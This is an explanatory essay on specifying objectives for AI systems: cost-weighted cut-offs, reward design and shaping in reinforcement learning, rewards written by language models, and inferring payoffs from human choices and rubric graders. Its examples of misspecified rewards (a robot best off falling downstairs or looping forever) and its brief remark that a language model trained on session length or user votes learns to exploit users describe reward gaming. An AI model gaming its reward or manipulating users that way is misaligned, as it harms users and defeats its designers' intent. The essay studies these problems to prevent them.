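Engineers with a large network that reports probabilities should usually train it without the costs and put the costs in the decision rule. *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning* points out that nobody knows the true probabilities in practice, which makes moving the cut-off to reflect the costs a rule of thumb. The engineers should therefore check that the reported probabilities are accurate near the cut-off. Of the patients for whom the model reports about 1%, roughly one in 100 should have pneumonia. If three in 100 do, the engineers can fit a correction. This check needs many patients, because 1,000 of them would include only about ten cases, and chance could easily make that six or fourteen.

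Weighted training is worth trying when the model has to be small, perhaps because it runs on a cheap device, and it may be necessary when a classifier reports only a label. It can also help when the harm from a mistake varies in ways that nobody can write down beforehand. For example, a robot might have a 5% chance of failing in a corridor and the same chance beside a staircase, where a failure does 100 times as much harm. If the engineers know where the stairs are, they can include both levels of harm in the decision rule. Otherwise, they can weight each past failure by the harm it did, or train a model to predict the harm directly. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* tries both methods.

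If there is time, the engineers can train one model with weighting and one without, then compare the total cost of each model's errors on patients left out of the training data. They should adjust the unweighted model's outputs before comparing, or weighted training will look better than it is.

Judgements about how bad each error is are also much easier to revise when they are in the decision rule. If the doctors decide that a missed case is only 49 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off moves from 1% to 2% without retraining the model. Two hospitals with different judgements can share a model. The rule can also use a full payoff table, which can treat confusing two diseases as a minor error if the treatment is the same. A single weight per disease cannot express this.

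If the engineers have already trained a model with weights, they can recover the probabilities by reversing the formula: q = p/(p + 99(1 − p)). A predicted 92% becomes 10% again. This lets them change the cut-off, but it doesn't recover anything the model failed to learn.

They also need to know why the weights were chosen, because a large weight may reflect rarity rather than harm, as in X's feed. Caplin and his co-authors note that an earlier pneumonia detector used a weight of about 0.99 because only 1.27% of its images showed the disease. With inverse-frequency weights and a 50% cut-off, a system recommends treatment whenever a patient's chance of pneumonia is higher than the rate of pneumonia in the training data. For this detector, that treats a missed case as about 78 times as bad as a false alarm. If another hospital used the same method on data with 0.3% pneumonia, the ratio would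 be about 332, although the disease would be no more dangerous.

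## Writing a reward function for decisions made in sequence

A hospital can apply a cut-off for pneumonia to one patient at a time, because treating one patient doesn't change who arrives next. In other systems, earlier decisions affect later ones. For example, a robot that carries medicine from the pharmacy to a ward picks a direction at every step, and each choice determines where it can go next.

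Engineers therefore score the whole sequence. The robot receives a reward r at each step, and its objective is the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state, and the robot has to learn one that makes this total large.

### Discounting and endings

The discount factor, γ, can change what the robot does even if every payoff stays the same. Suppose the robot has enough charge for one more delivery. A nearby delivery is worth 10 and takes 5 steps, and an urgent one is worth 100 and takes 50. With γ = 0.99, they are worth 9.5 and 60.5 when the robot sets off, so it makes the urgent delivery. With γ = 0.9, they are worth 5.9 and 0.5, so it makes the nearby one, as it would for any γ below about 0.95.

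The length of a step also affects the trade-off. If the engineers let the robot choose twice as often, the urgent delivery takes 100 steps, and its value with γ = 0.99 drops to 36.6. To keep the old trade-off, they would have to raise γ to about 0.995.

The designer must also decide when an episode ends. Suppose there is no discounting (γ = 1) and the robot loses 1 per step until it reaches the ward, a sensible way to encourage speed. The ward is 30 steps away and an open staircase is 2 steps away. If a fall also ends the episode, with a penalty of 20, the total reward is −22 for falling and −30 for reaching the ward, so the best policy is to fall down the stairs.

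Adding a constant can cause similar trouble. The bank could add 2 to every entry in its payoff table without changing any decision. But if the designer adds 2 to the robot's reward for every step, −1 becomes +1 and the robot does best by never arriving. Brad Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, explains that adding a constant is safe if all possible sequences from a given state have the same length, which they don't when a task ends at a goal or a failure.

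### Searching for a reward that works

The designer could give a reward of 1 for arriving and 0 otherwise. This describes the aim well, but the reward also has to guide learning. A robot that starts by moving at random may almost never arrive, and until it does, it has nothing to learn from.

Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto separated these two jobs in 2009 when they defined the reward design problem. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem in four parts: a model of the world, a set of candidate reward functions, a learning algorithm A that turns a reward function r into a policy, and a fitness function F that scores the policy. The designer looks for the r that maximises F(A(r)).

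F should express the designer's payoffs, and the reward r is only a means of getting a policy that does well on F. If the algorithm always found the best policy for whatever reward it received, no other reward would work better than F, provided F could be written as a reward for each step. Real algorithms stop early or get stuck, so a different reward may produce a policy that does better on F.

Singh and his co-authors tested this on a simulated animal in a grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The animal can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and F counts the steps on which it has just eaten. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, report the best reward that Singh's team found:

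| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Fed | 1.0 | 0.5 |

F gives 0 to both hungry states and 1 to both fed ones. The best reward function instead gives a hungry animal 0.04 more if it has drunk, because drinking is a step towards eating. It also gives a fed animal half as much when it isn't thirsty as when it is, which nobody would write down as a statement of what they value.

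### Paying for progress

Rewards for intermediate steps easily go wrong. Suppose the robot starts 5 steps from the ward and gets +1 for each step towards it and 0 for any other step. Going straight there earns 5, but stepping forwards and backwards for 200 steps earns 100, so the reward function favours moving back and forth over going straight to the ward.

Ordinary discounting doesn't help. With γ = 0.99, going straight to the ward is worth 4.9, and stepping back and forth forever is worth about 50. One step from the ward, the robot earns 1 by arriving, but turning back and continuing the loop is worth γ/(1 − γ²), which is more than 1 whenever γ is above 0.62. With a γ of 0.62 or less, a reward ten steps away would lose over 99% of its value.

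The designer can fix this by charging 1 for each step away. A step forwards and a step back then cancel. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell generalised this in 1999 as potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds a bonus for moving from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

(This F is the usual symbol for the shaping bonus and has nothing to do with fitness.) Suppose Φ is minus the distance to the ward, and γ = 1. Around a loop that starts and finishes at s₀, the bonuses add up to

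[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s₀) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = 0

because each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. On a route to the ward, everything cancels except the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. The robot gets the same total bonus of 5 by any route, so the bonus cannot change which route is best.

When γ is below 1, the bonuses around a loop no longer add up to zero, but looping still brings no advantage. With γ = 0.9, stepping forwards earns 0.9 × (−4) + 5 = 1.4. Stepping back earns −0.5, which is worth −0.45 after discounting, so the loop earns 0.95. The robot then starts its trip two steps late, which reduces the value of the bonuses on that trip from 5 to 0.81 × 5 = 4.05, so the total with the loop is 0.95 + 4.05 = 5, the same as without it.

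The designer also has to give every ending the same potential, usually zero. The robot then collects the same 5 in shaping rewards for falling downstairs as for arriving, so only the original rewards distinguish the two outcomes. Knox adds that the guarantee assumes a task that is sure to end and a learner that keeps a separate estimate for each state, and that people often overlook these assumptions. A large neural network doesn't keep separate estimates, so shaping may still affect the behavior it ends up learning.

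Knox advises designers to write a reward that measures outcomes, check it, and only then add shaping as a separate term. They can then plot the original reward during training to see whether the robot is improving. Few designers seem to do this. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) found shaping in most of the driving papers they reviewed, such as shaping to keep the car near the centre of the lane.

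### Goals that no step-by-step reward can express

So far the reward has depended only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. Researchers call this a Markov reward, and some reasonable goals can't be expressed this way.

Suppose the robot meets two people in a corridor, one after the other. The hospital doesn't mind whether the robot always keeps left or always keeps right, but the robot must never mix the two, because people need to know what to expect. Let L₁ and R₁ be the rewards for keeping left and right at the first person, and L₂ and R₂ the rewards at the second.

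| Policy | Total reward | Acceptable? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left, left | L₁ + L₂ | Yes |
| Right, right | R₁ + R₂ | Yes |
| Left, right | L₁ + R₂ | No |
| Right, left | R₁ + L₂ | No |

The two acceptable totals add up to L₁ + L₂ + R₁ + R₂, and so do the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable policies therefore can't both score higher than both unacceptable ones, whatever numbers the designer picks. Discounting only rescales L₂ and R₂, so it doesn't change this result.

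Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that there are goals that no Markov reward function can express, whether the designer specifies a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of sequences. They also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small random worlds. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no matching reward, and such sets became more common as the acceptable policies grew less alike.

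Abel and colleagues also give an efficient test for whether a suitable reward exists. For each acceptable policy, and for each policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single action, the algorithm computes how often the system would take each action in each state. It then searches for rewards that rank the acceptable policies above the others, and reports failure if there are none. The test requires a finite world, and the designer must know how that world works. A reward that works in one building may also fail in another. Abel and colleagues show that even when a goal has a suitable reward in each of several worlds, there may be no single reward that works in all of them.

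The easiest remedy in the corridor is to choose a side, since "always keep left" is easy to reward. If the hospital wants to allow both sides, the designer can add the robot's last choice to the state and give a reward of 1 for repeating it. The state only needs to include that one choice, however many people the robot meets. Goals that depend on more of the past need more memory, which can quickly make the number of states too large to learn from.

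### Conditions on the designer's preferences

Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that any goal can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out when this is true of a Markov reward. They start from a person's preferences between histories (sequences of what happened), including gambles between histories, and prove that a suitable reward and discount exist if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

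- **Completeness:** the person can compare any two gambles, even if only to say they are equally good.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** mixing A and B with the same chance of C doesn't change which is better.
- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal γ-indifference:** putting the same step t in front of A and B multiplies the difference in their value by γ(t), a number from 0 to 1 that depends only on t.

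The first four conditions are the standard ones for expected utility. The last lets us write the value of a history as the reward for its first step plus γ(t) times the value of the rest. It rules out the corridor goal, because keeping left at the second person is better after keeping left at the first and worse after keeping right. Since γ(t) is between 0 and 1, it can shrink the difference in value between two options but can't reverse which one is better.

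In this account the discount, γ(t), is part of the goal. If γ(t) is 1, the person doesn't mind which of two equally likely histories is delayed, even when one is much better than the other. Engineers often set γ to make learning easier, which may unintentionally change the goal.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) points out that the theorem also relies on assumptions connecting preferences between policies to preferences between outcomes. Bowling and colleagues assume that one policy is at least as good as another if, from some point on, the history it produces is always at least as good as the history the other produces.

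A fixed limit on risk violates the independence condition. Suppose the hospital wants as many deliveries as possible, with at most a 1% chance of a spill per day. Plan A makes 10 deliveries with a 2% chance of a spill, and plan B makes 6 with none. Plan B is better because A exceeds the limit. Now suppose a coin toss decides each morning whether the robot works or stays parked. Plan A then averages 5 deliveries with a 1% chance of a spill, which is allowed. Plan B averages 3, so A is better.

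A reward can't reproduce this reversal. If the penalty for a spill equals the reward for 100 deliveries, A is better with or without the coin toss. If it equals the reward for 300, B is better in both cases. The hospital can accept a penalty of this kind, or engineers can keep the limit outside the reward and use a training method that handles constraints separately.

A reward function can capture some attitudes to risk if the planner keeps a record of what has happened so far. The passenger with a train to catch cares about the total length of the trip, so a planner that tracks elapsed time can penalise lateness directly.

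The experiments on preference reversals showed that people's choices violate these conditions. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is different from the behaviour of someone pursuing it. That is a fair defence of the theorem, but the designer still has to turn inconsistent answers into a consistent goal before any reward can represent it.

### Trial and error

Most designers write a reward, train a system, look at what it does and adjust the reward. In the survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of 24 reinforcement learning experts had designed their latest reward this way.

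The team then asked 30 experts to choose an algorithm, its settings and a reward, and to train the best agent they could in the world with food and water. Although the world was only a small grid, 53% of them wrote a reward whose best policy was not the one the task called for. The researchers found that the experts tended to judge each state and action in isolation, while the algorithm adds the rewards up. For example, if being hungry but not thirsty scores as much as being fed, the animal gets the most reward by staying at the water. The bonus for each step towards the ward comes from the same mistake.

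The study also found that 68% of the experts had overfitted their reward, which worked with their own algorithm and settings but did worse than an alternative across a wider range of algorithms and settings. In separate computer experiments on 5,196 rewards, rankings under one learning setup were largely unrelated to rankings under another. Engineers who change the algorithm or the discount factor therefore have reason to test the reward again. A small grid and a short exercise aren't much like a real project, but experts on real projects usually can't calculate the best policy to check their work.

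### Rewards written by language models

A language model can write dozens of candidate rewards as code. Eureka, a 2023 system, had a model write rewards, trained a robot on each and gave the model the resulting statistics so that it could revise the rewards. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) notes that these statistics can't show whether a robot pushed a parcel to its destination or threw it there.

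Their Reward Design Agent (RDA) also uses video. A person supplies an instruction and a simulator. GPT-5 splits the instruction into subtasks and writes several candidate reward functions, and the system trains a policy on each. GPT-5 then evaluates video of the results, scoring every subtask from 0 to 1 and explaining what went wrong, and revises the subtasks and the best reward function. The process runs for five rounds with eight candidates per round, for a total of 40 training runs.

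| Tasks in simulation | Reward | Follows the instruction | Completes the task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 tabletop tasks | Written by people | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| | Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| | RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 4 humanoid tasks | Written by people | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| | Eureka | 0.47 | Slightly above RDA |
| | RDA | 0.70 | 0.42 |

In one task, a robot was instructed to stay in contact with a parcel while pushing it. Under an early policy, the robot always delivered the parcel but leaned on it with its torso, and the policy scored only 0.30 for following the instruction. GPT-5 identified the weak hand contact and multiplied the reward for forward movement by the amount of contact from whichever hand was touching the parcel less. With a weighted sum, the robot could have pushed faster to make up for not touching the parcel with one hand. After further rounds, the score reached 0.68.

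Another model, GPT-4.1, scored how well the instructions were followed, and no person checked its scores, so any blind spot shared by the two models would go undetected. People still had to specify how the robot should move. Lee and colleagues wrote the humanoid instructions themselves, and throwing the parcel counts as a failure only because they asked for a push.

Qian and colleagues study instructions that depend on what the robot has already done. One of their simulated robots has to carry apples and eggs to a sink, alternating between them. A reward based on the current state and action can't express this if the state doesn't include the last item delivered. Their method therefore uses one reward for choosing the next subtask, which can depend on the previous subtask, and another for how the robot carries it out, such as avoiding a stool while fetching an egg.

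People supply the list of subtasks, a description of the desired behaviour, and existing rewards for completing the task and its parts. GPT-4o writes 24 candidate reward functions, and the system discards any that have faulty code or produce policies that fail the task. It does not revise the candidates. The researchers used hand-written scores to compare the results with those from ordinary "flat" rewards written by the same model. The table shows how many of the policies that completed the task also got the highest possible score.

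| Simulated world | Flat reward | Two-level reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rescue supplies | 12.5% | 69.2% |
| Apples and eggs | 0% | 62.5% |
| Making a salad | 10.0% | 92.9% |

Thirty people also rated videos from two of these worlds on a scale of 1 to 5. For overall behaviour in the rescue task, they gave the two-level policies 4.64 and the flat ones 3.46. For chopping the salad ingredients in the right order, the ratings were 4.47 and 1.70.

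The flat rewards did not take the previous subtask as input, so in the first two worlds they could match the full instructions only by luck. A fairer comparison would have included the previous subtask in the state. The salad result is stronger evidence because a flat reward could express the chopping order there, but only one candidate did. Someone still has to divide the task into sensible parts and choose among the candidates that pass.

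Both methods train policies while choosing a reward, which is impractical if each trial is slow or dangerous. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) presents EARS, a method that avoids this. EARS starts from a description of the task and of what the system can observe. Two language models, one in the role of a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, together produce a short list of measures and a plausible range for each. The software then generates pairs of outcomes, such as few critical cases under a long lockdown and more cases under a lighter one. It collects judgements of which outcome is better and fits weights to them, much as Shi and Knox's method does with imaginary trips.

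Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on simulations of lockdown policy, insulin doses and motorway traffic. They hid a reward, gave a language model a description of its aims, and had the model answer the questions. They ranked 500 sequences by the hidden reward and by the one EARS produced, and measured the agreement on a scale from −1 to 1. For an insulin reward that put health risks first, EARS scored 0.85, compared with 0.27 when a model wrote the reward directly from the same description. A much more detailed description didn't help the direct method, which scored 0.21. Models may therefore be better at comparing specific outcomes than at setting weights, as people often are. EARS also did better in most of the other tests, but worse on one of the traffic rewards.

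The 500 sequences came from systems being trained on the hidden reward. A system trained on the EARS reward might behave in ways that none of those sequences show, but the researchers did not train one. They also did not have people answer the questions, and they say it is still unclear whether people can make sense of imaginary outcomes that may be physically impossible.

Their insulin simulation had a second hidden reward, which prioritized the cost of treatment and the risk of death. EARS scored 0.89 on this reward. It can fit weights to either set of priorities, but a person has to decide which set to describe.

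## Learning the payoffs from examples of human judgement

A fraud analyst may find it easy to decide whether to refuse a payment but be unable to say what a wrong refusal costs in dollars. Engineers can work backwards from such decisions, looking for payoffs that would explain what people choose, do or write.

| Method | Evidence | Assumption about the person | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparisons | Choices between two options | Picks the better option more often the better it is | A reward for each option |
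| Inverse reinforcement learning | What someone does, step by step | Knows the situation and acts nearly as well as possible | Rewards that would explain the behaviour |
| Inverse reward design | A written reward, and the situations its author had in mind | Wrote a reward that works well in those situations | Probabilities for what the author intended |
| Rubric with a model as grader | Written criteria or principles | Listed what matters and weighted it correctly | A score for each new answer |

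### Choices between two options

Suppose a bank asks its analysts whether to phone the customer about a suspicious payment (A) or refuse it (B), and they choose A 75% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns this into a difference in reward r by assuming that

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The odds of choosing A are then e^(r(A) − r(B)). Here they are 3 to 1, so the reward for phoning is higher by ln 3, or about 1.10. With only 100 answers, the true difference could easily be anywhere from 0.65 to 1.55.

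Shi and Knox also use choices between pairs of options to find one person's weights, but they treat every answer as final. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that people sometimes contradict themselves, and uses how often they do so to measure how far apart two options are in value.

The bank can check whether the model fits its analysts' choices. If they prefer phoning to refusing 75% of the time, and refusing to releasing the money 75% of the time, each preference has odds of 3 to 1. The model multiplies these odds to get 9 to 1, so it predicts that the analysts will prefer phoning to releasing 90% of the time. If they do so only 70% of the time, the model can't fit their choices with a single scale of rewards.

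To score options that nobody has compared, engineers train a neural network to calculate the reward from a description of each option. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes the common practice of fitting a network that predicts which option people will choose, then inferring a reward function from it. Developers of language models use this method in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which they train the model to produce answers that score highly under the learned reward.

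The rewards measure how reliably people prefer one option to another, which may have little to do with how much is at stake. If 99% of analysts would choose a letter that spells the customer's name correctly over one that misspells it, the correct letter gets a reward 4.6 higher. That is four times the gap between phoning and refusing, although the misspelling costs the bank almost nothing. To use these rewards in its payoff table, the bank would also have to ask about options with known dollar amounts.

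The model also gives the same difference whether individual analysts waver or disagree with each other. The difference is 1.10 if every analyst chooses to phone three times in four, and it is still 1.10 if three-quarters of them always phone and the rest always refuse.

### What people do

Inverse reinforcement learning infers payoffs from behaviour. Suppose a hospital porter walks 30 steps to a ward, although a route through a waiting room takes 20. If each step carries a penalty of 1, the porter must put the penalty for disturbing the patients at 10 or more. When building work later lengthens the usual route to 45 steps, the porter cuts through the waiting room, so that penalty can be at most 25.

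A robot that only copied the porter's movements could not find its way around another hospital. One that had learned the penalty for a disturbance could go round the waiting room when that took 5 extra steps and through it when going round took 40 extra steps. If going round took 15 extra steps, the robot would have to guess, because the porter's choices fit any penalty between 10 and 25 steps.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who set out the first algorithms for this problem in 2000, pointed out that a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because no action would then be a mistake. Every method therefore needs a further rule for choosing among the rewards that fit. In 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed a popular one, which makes the probability of each route proportional to e raised to its total reward. With two routes, this is the Bradley–Terry model again.

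Behaviour also depends on what people know. If the porter had never noticed the door to the waiting room, the long walk would not be evidence of how much the porter values the patients' comfort.

### A written reward as a clue

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Smitha Milli and colleagues start from a reward that someone has already written. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), they treat it as evidence about the reward the author intended, and assume that

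P(written reward | intended reward) ∝ e^(βV)

where V is how well the behaviour produced by the written reward would score on the intended one, in the situations the author had in mind. A higher β means a more careful author. Bayes' rule then turns this into probabilities for the intended reward.

Suppose an engineer designs a delivery robot for a building where the floors are always dry, and writes a reward of −1 per step. In a second building, the shortest route is 10 steps across a wet floor, and going round takes 14. A robot that took the reward literally would cross. But the engineer had no reason to include a penalty for crossing wet floors, however bad that might be, because the first building had none. The reward is therefore no evidence about the size of the penalty. If penalties of 0 and 50 were equally likely before the robot saw the reward, they are still equally likely afterwards.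 The expected total is then −35 for crossing and −14 for going round, so the robot should go round.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid where lava appeared only after the designer had written the reward. A robot that considered the possible rewards and planned cautiously mostly avoided the lava.

The method requires the robot to recognise that a wet floor is new, and someone has to choose the starting probabilities. A robot that treats everything new as dangerous will also go round a harmless new carpet. The method also assumes that written rewards work in the situations their designers had in mind. That seems optimistic, because more than half of the experts in the study by Booth and colleagues failed to write a suitable reward for a small grid.

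### Written criteria and a model to apply them

A rubric is a list of criteria for marking an answer. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 professionals in law and finance wrote 1,100 questions and rubrics containing 19,356 criteria in total. They rated how important or harmful each criterion was on a six-level scale, then gave it a weight between −10 and 10. A separate group of experts agreed with 93.9% of the criteria.

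A language model checks an answer against a set of weighted criteria. The score is the total weight of the criteria the answer meets, minus any penalties, divided by the highest possible total. If a question has criteria worth 9, 5 and 2 points and a penalty of 8 for misleading advice, an answer that meets the first two criteria but also misleads gets (9 + 5 − 8)/16, or 0.375. Developers can also write general principles that apply to every question. They can use the scores as a reward in training.

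A rubric comes closest to writing the payoffs down. Experts set the weights themselves, and the model judges whether an answer "explains the tax risk" or "misleads the client", a judgement that would be very hard to program.

### Predicting the judgement in familiar cases

All four methods use examples of people's past judgements to estimate what people would judge next. They therefore treat working out a payoff as a prediction problem, whereas Agrawal and colleagues claimed in their 2019 chapter that it takes human understanding and "is not a prediction problem".

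One of the chapter's authors now largely accepts this. In the podcast Justified Posteriors' *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines*, Goldfarb agrees that a machine could in principle learn to predict judgement with enough data, though there may never be enough and people's tastes change. (He credits the idea to Prat's comment on the chapter, although Prat argued the opposite there.)

A machine might predict the judgement a person would give in a familiar kind of case, or it might supply a judgement in a kind of case that nobody has judged. Most of the recent evidence concerns familiar cases.

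In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked experts from 44 occupations to compare pieces of work, such as reports and slide decks, on 220 tasks, and trained a model to make the same comparisons. *MKA* (2026) tested a grader on factual checks, such as whether a calculated value is within an allowed margin. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five models with three people who graded answers to questions about culture.

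| Task | Measure | Models and people | People with each other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *GDPval*: choose the better piece of work | Agreement | 66% | 71% |
| *PRBench*: decide whether an answer meets a criterion (101 tasks) | Cohen's κ | 0.54 to 0.61 | 0.59 |
| *MKA*: factual checks | Agreement | 96.2% | 99.8% |
| *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*: rate the quality of an answer | Correlation | 0.42 | 0.47 |

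Cohen's κ (kappa) measures agreement corrected for chance, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), two physicians graded 911 items in answers to patients. They agreed on 75.6% of the items but would have agreed on about 50% by chance, so κ was only 0.51.

These results are strong evidence against the 2019 assumption for familiar cases. On *PRBench*, two of the three models agreed with an expert about as well as another expert did. Similarly, in *LexRubric* (2026), a model agreed with three legal experts on 79% of items on average. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found that agreement with experts ranged from 66% to 96% across 13 studies, with a median of 83%. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports 89.3% agreement on 664 items for a grader used in training, although the human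 raters were two of the paper's authors.

A small gap in agreement can mean a larger gap in accuracy. If every comparison in *GDPval* has a right answer and graders make mistakes independently, two equally accurate experts who agree 71% of the time must each be right about 82% of the time. A model that agrees with them 66% of the time must be right about 75% of the time. The model therefore trails the experts by about 8 points in accuracy, compared with 5 in agreement. Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider the model a full substitute for experts.

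In the earlier example of judging whether to release a payment, 75% accuracy would be enough to do better than always phoning the customer, but it would be far too low if a mistake could cost 100.

The models do worst where the criteria are least definite. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, agreement between models and people fell from 88% to 58% and 66% of the level among people when the same people and models applied two rubrics that were more subjective. In law, *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) found that models were too lenient because they confused similar legal concepts. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) lists other known faults, including favouring a model's own writing and being swayed by the order of the answers.

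Agreement among several models does not necessarily show that they are right. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this with five models. They found the parts of a rubric that the models disagreed about most and had another model rewrite those parts. On one of three datasets, a collection of summaries, the five models then agreed with each other more, but their agreement with experts did not detectably change. On the other two, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the targets set in advance.

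### Habit and temptation

A model that predicts someone's choices perfectly may still be a poor guide to what they value. Suppose a man scrolling through his phone at midnight picks celebrity gossip over a long article 75% of the time. Asked the next morning, he says 75% of the time that the article would have been the better choice. The Bradley–Terry model gives gossip a reward 1.10 higher than the article's if engineers fit it to his clicks, and 1.10 lower if they fit it to his answers. Collecting more clicks would make the first estimate more precise, but it would not resolve the disagreement between the two.

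Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues described the inversion problem in recommender systems, where it is hard to infer users' preferences from their clicks because clicks also reflect habit, impulse and mistaken beliefs. An article in Every similarly warns that a language model trained to maximise session length or users' votes learns to exploit users' preferences.

One reply is to include the weakness in the model. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman (2016) did this for people who give in to temptation. If someone sets out for a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way, their algorithm can infer that the person values the café's food more and was tempted. This works if the engineers model the right weakness, but the person might instead have preferred doughnuts all along and taken a roundabout route to the shop. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018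 that observing behaviour is not enough to separate a person's values from their mistakes, even with a preference for simpler explanations.

Designers can instead collect better evidence by asking people after they have had time to think. Experts in *GDPval* spent more than an hour on each comparison, which leaves less room for impulse than a click does. But considered answers can depend on the wording of the question, and people may say they prefer the long article because it sounds respectable.

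A company that trains on clicks chooses to count what users want in the moment and ignore what they think of it later. Overriding clicks also risks imposing the company's own view of what is good for people, so the company could at least ask users which of their judgements they want it to follow.

The objection is weaker, but still applies, when professionals judge someone else's case. Inverse reinforcement learning treats an analyst who refuses every large foreign payment out of habit as one who places a very low value on foreign trade.

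### Cases nobody has judged

Hisada and colleagues examined what happens when a rubric moves to a new setting. They took 79 consultations from HealthBench, a set of health questions with criteria written by physicians, and adapted them for Japan. They then compared the adapted version with a plain machine translation, using answers from 18 models.

The translation ranked the models in nearly the same order. But on the criteria that the adaptation had changed, 17.7% of verdicts differed, compared with 7.3% when the grader marked the same answers again. The translated criteria gave no credit for some advice that is right in Japan and penalised other advice under foreign rules. In one case, a criterion changed only by swapping in the name of a Japanese cough syrup would have penalised a true statement about the syrup's ingredients.

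To fix this, GPT-5.5 searched Japanese medical sources and drafted new criteria, and specialists rewrote only 4.4% of the criteria from scratch. Other physicians, who did not know where each criterion came from, objected to 5.0% of the model's drafts that the specialists had adopted and to 14.1% of the plain translations they had kept.

This is good evidence that a model can adapt judgements to a setting where the original examples don't fit. It is weaker evidence about cases nobody has judged, because Japanese doctors had already settled most of these questions in guidelines that the model could look up. The researchers also told the model not to change the weight of each criterion, so only a physician could do that.

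The bank's swindled customer is a harder case if all the analysts' past decisions concern stolen cards. Suppose one payoff function counts the money the bank loses and another counts the money criminals gain. Both explain the past decisions equally well, because both value approving a stolen-card payment at −100. Now a caller persuades a customer to pay a swindler, and the bank has no duty to refund the money. The first function values approving this payment at +2 and the second at −100, and we could not tell which is right from any number of stolen-card cases.

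A language model trained on a great deal of text about scams would probably recommend stopping the payment. If the bank's managers would agree on reflection, the model has predicted their judgement in a case they had not yet considered, which is more than Agrawal and colleagues allowed for. But the only way to check is to ask the managers, and they may have no settled view until they have argued about how far the bank should protect customers from their own decisions.

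Those who expect machines to manage new cases can reply that people have no special access to the answer either. People reason from similar cases, and a model can do that too. In the podcast, co-host Seth Benzell suggests that people are better at noticing when the context has changed. For example, umbrellas normally mean rain, but in Hong Kong they were also a sign of protest. His co-host, Andrey Fradkin, answers that a model could read the news and check the forecast. Goldfarb considers misreading the umbrellas a failure of prediction, and says the judgement lies in deciding how much effort to put into avoiding that mistake.

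Better models will probably make fewer mistakes about what is happening in a new case. But if the people concerned have not decided how bad each outcome would be, there is no judgement for a model to learn.

Marklund and colleagues point out more generally that a learned reward cannot contain more information about what its designer wants than the designer supplied. A choice between two options supplies at most one bit. They prove that, under certain conditions, a very capable system that maximises a fixed reward for outcomes would need an impractical number of bits to be safe. A model's general knowledge might already cover much of what people want, but the designer would still have to check that it did.

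### The work left for people

Someone has to choose whose judgements to copy. Fraud analysts may care less about embarrassing an honest customer than complaints staff do, and a model fitted to one group's judgements would treat payments differently from a model fitted to the other's. A bank that buys a ready-made grader leaves this choice to the seller. Goldfarb advises organisations to work out what matters to them before they meet vendors, who will otherwise persuade them to want whatever the product delivers.

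The choice of cases also matters. In their 2018 paper, Agrawal and colleagues suggest sometimes withholding the machine's prediction to see how people judge without it. Analysts who see a prediction that a payment is probably legitimate will mostly look for reasons to stop it, so their recorded interventions include few cases where they found a reason to take a risk. The bank could hide the prediction for a small random share of payments. It could also add rare cases, such as swindles, that a random sample would almost never contain.

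Experts have to write or approve any rubric the bank uses, and the high agreement rates for graders depend on this work. *PRBench* tested how well models applied criteria that professionals had already written, weighted and checked. A model can draft the criteria, as in the Japanese study, but the specialists there still read every one.

Finally, someone has to notice when the examples no longer cover the cases the system handles. Disagreement among models or annotators is a useful warning. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reduces the reward for an action when several models, or several annotators, give it different values. This prevented most failures in simulations, but the annotators were simulated too. The method would not help with the swindled customer if every model had learned to count only the bank's losses, because the models would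 all agree.

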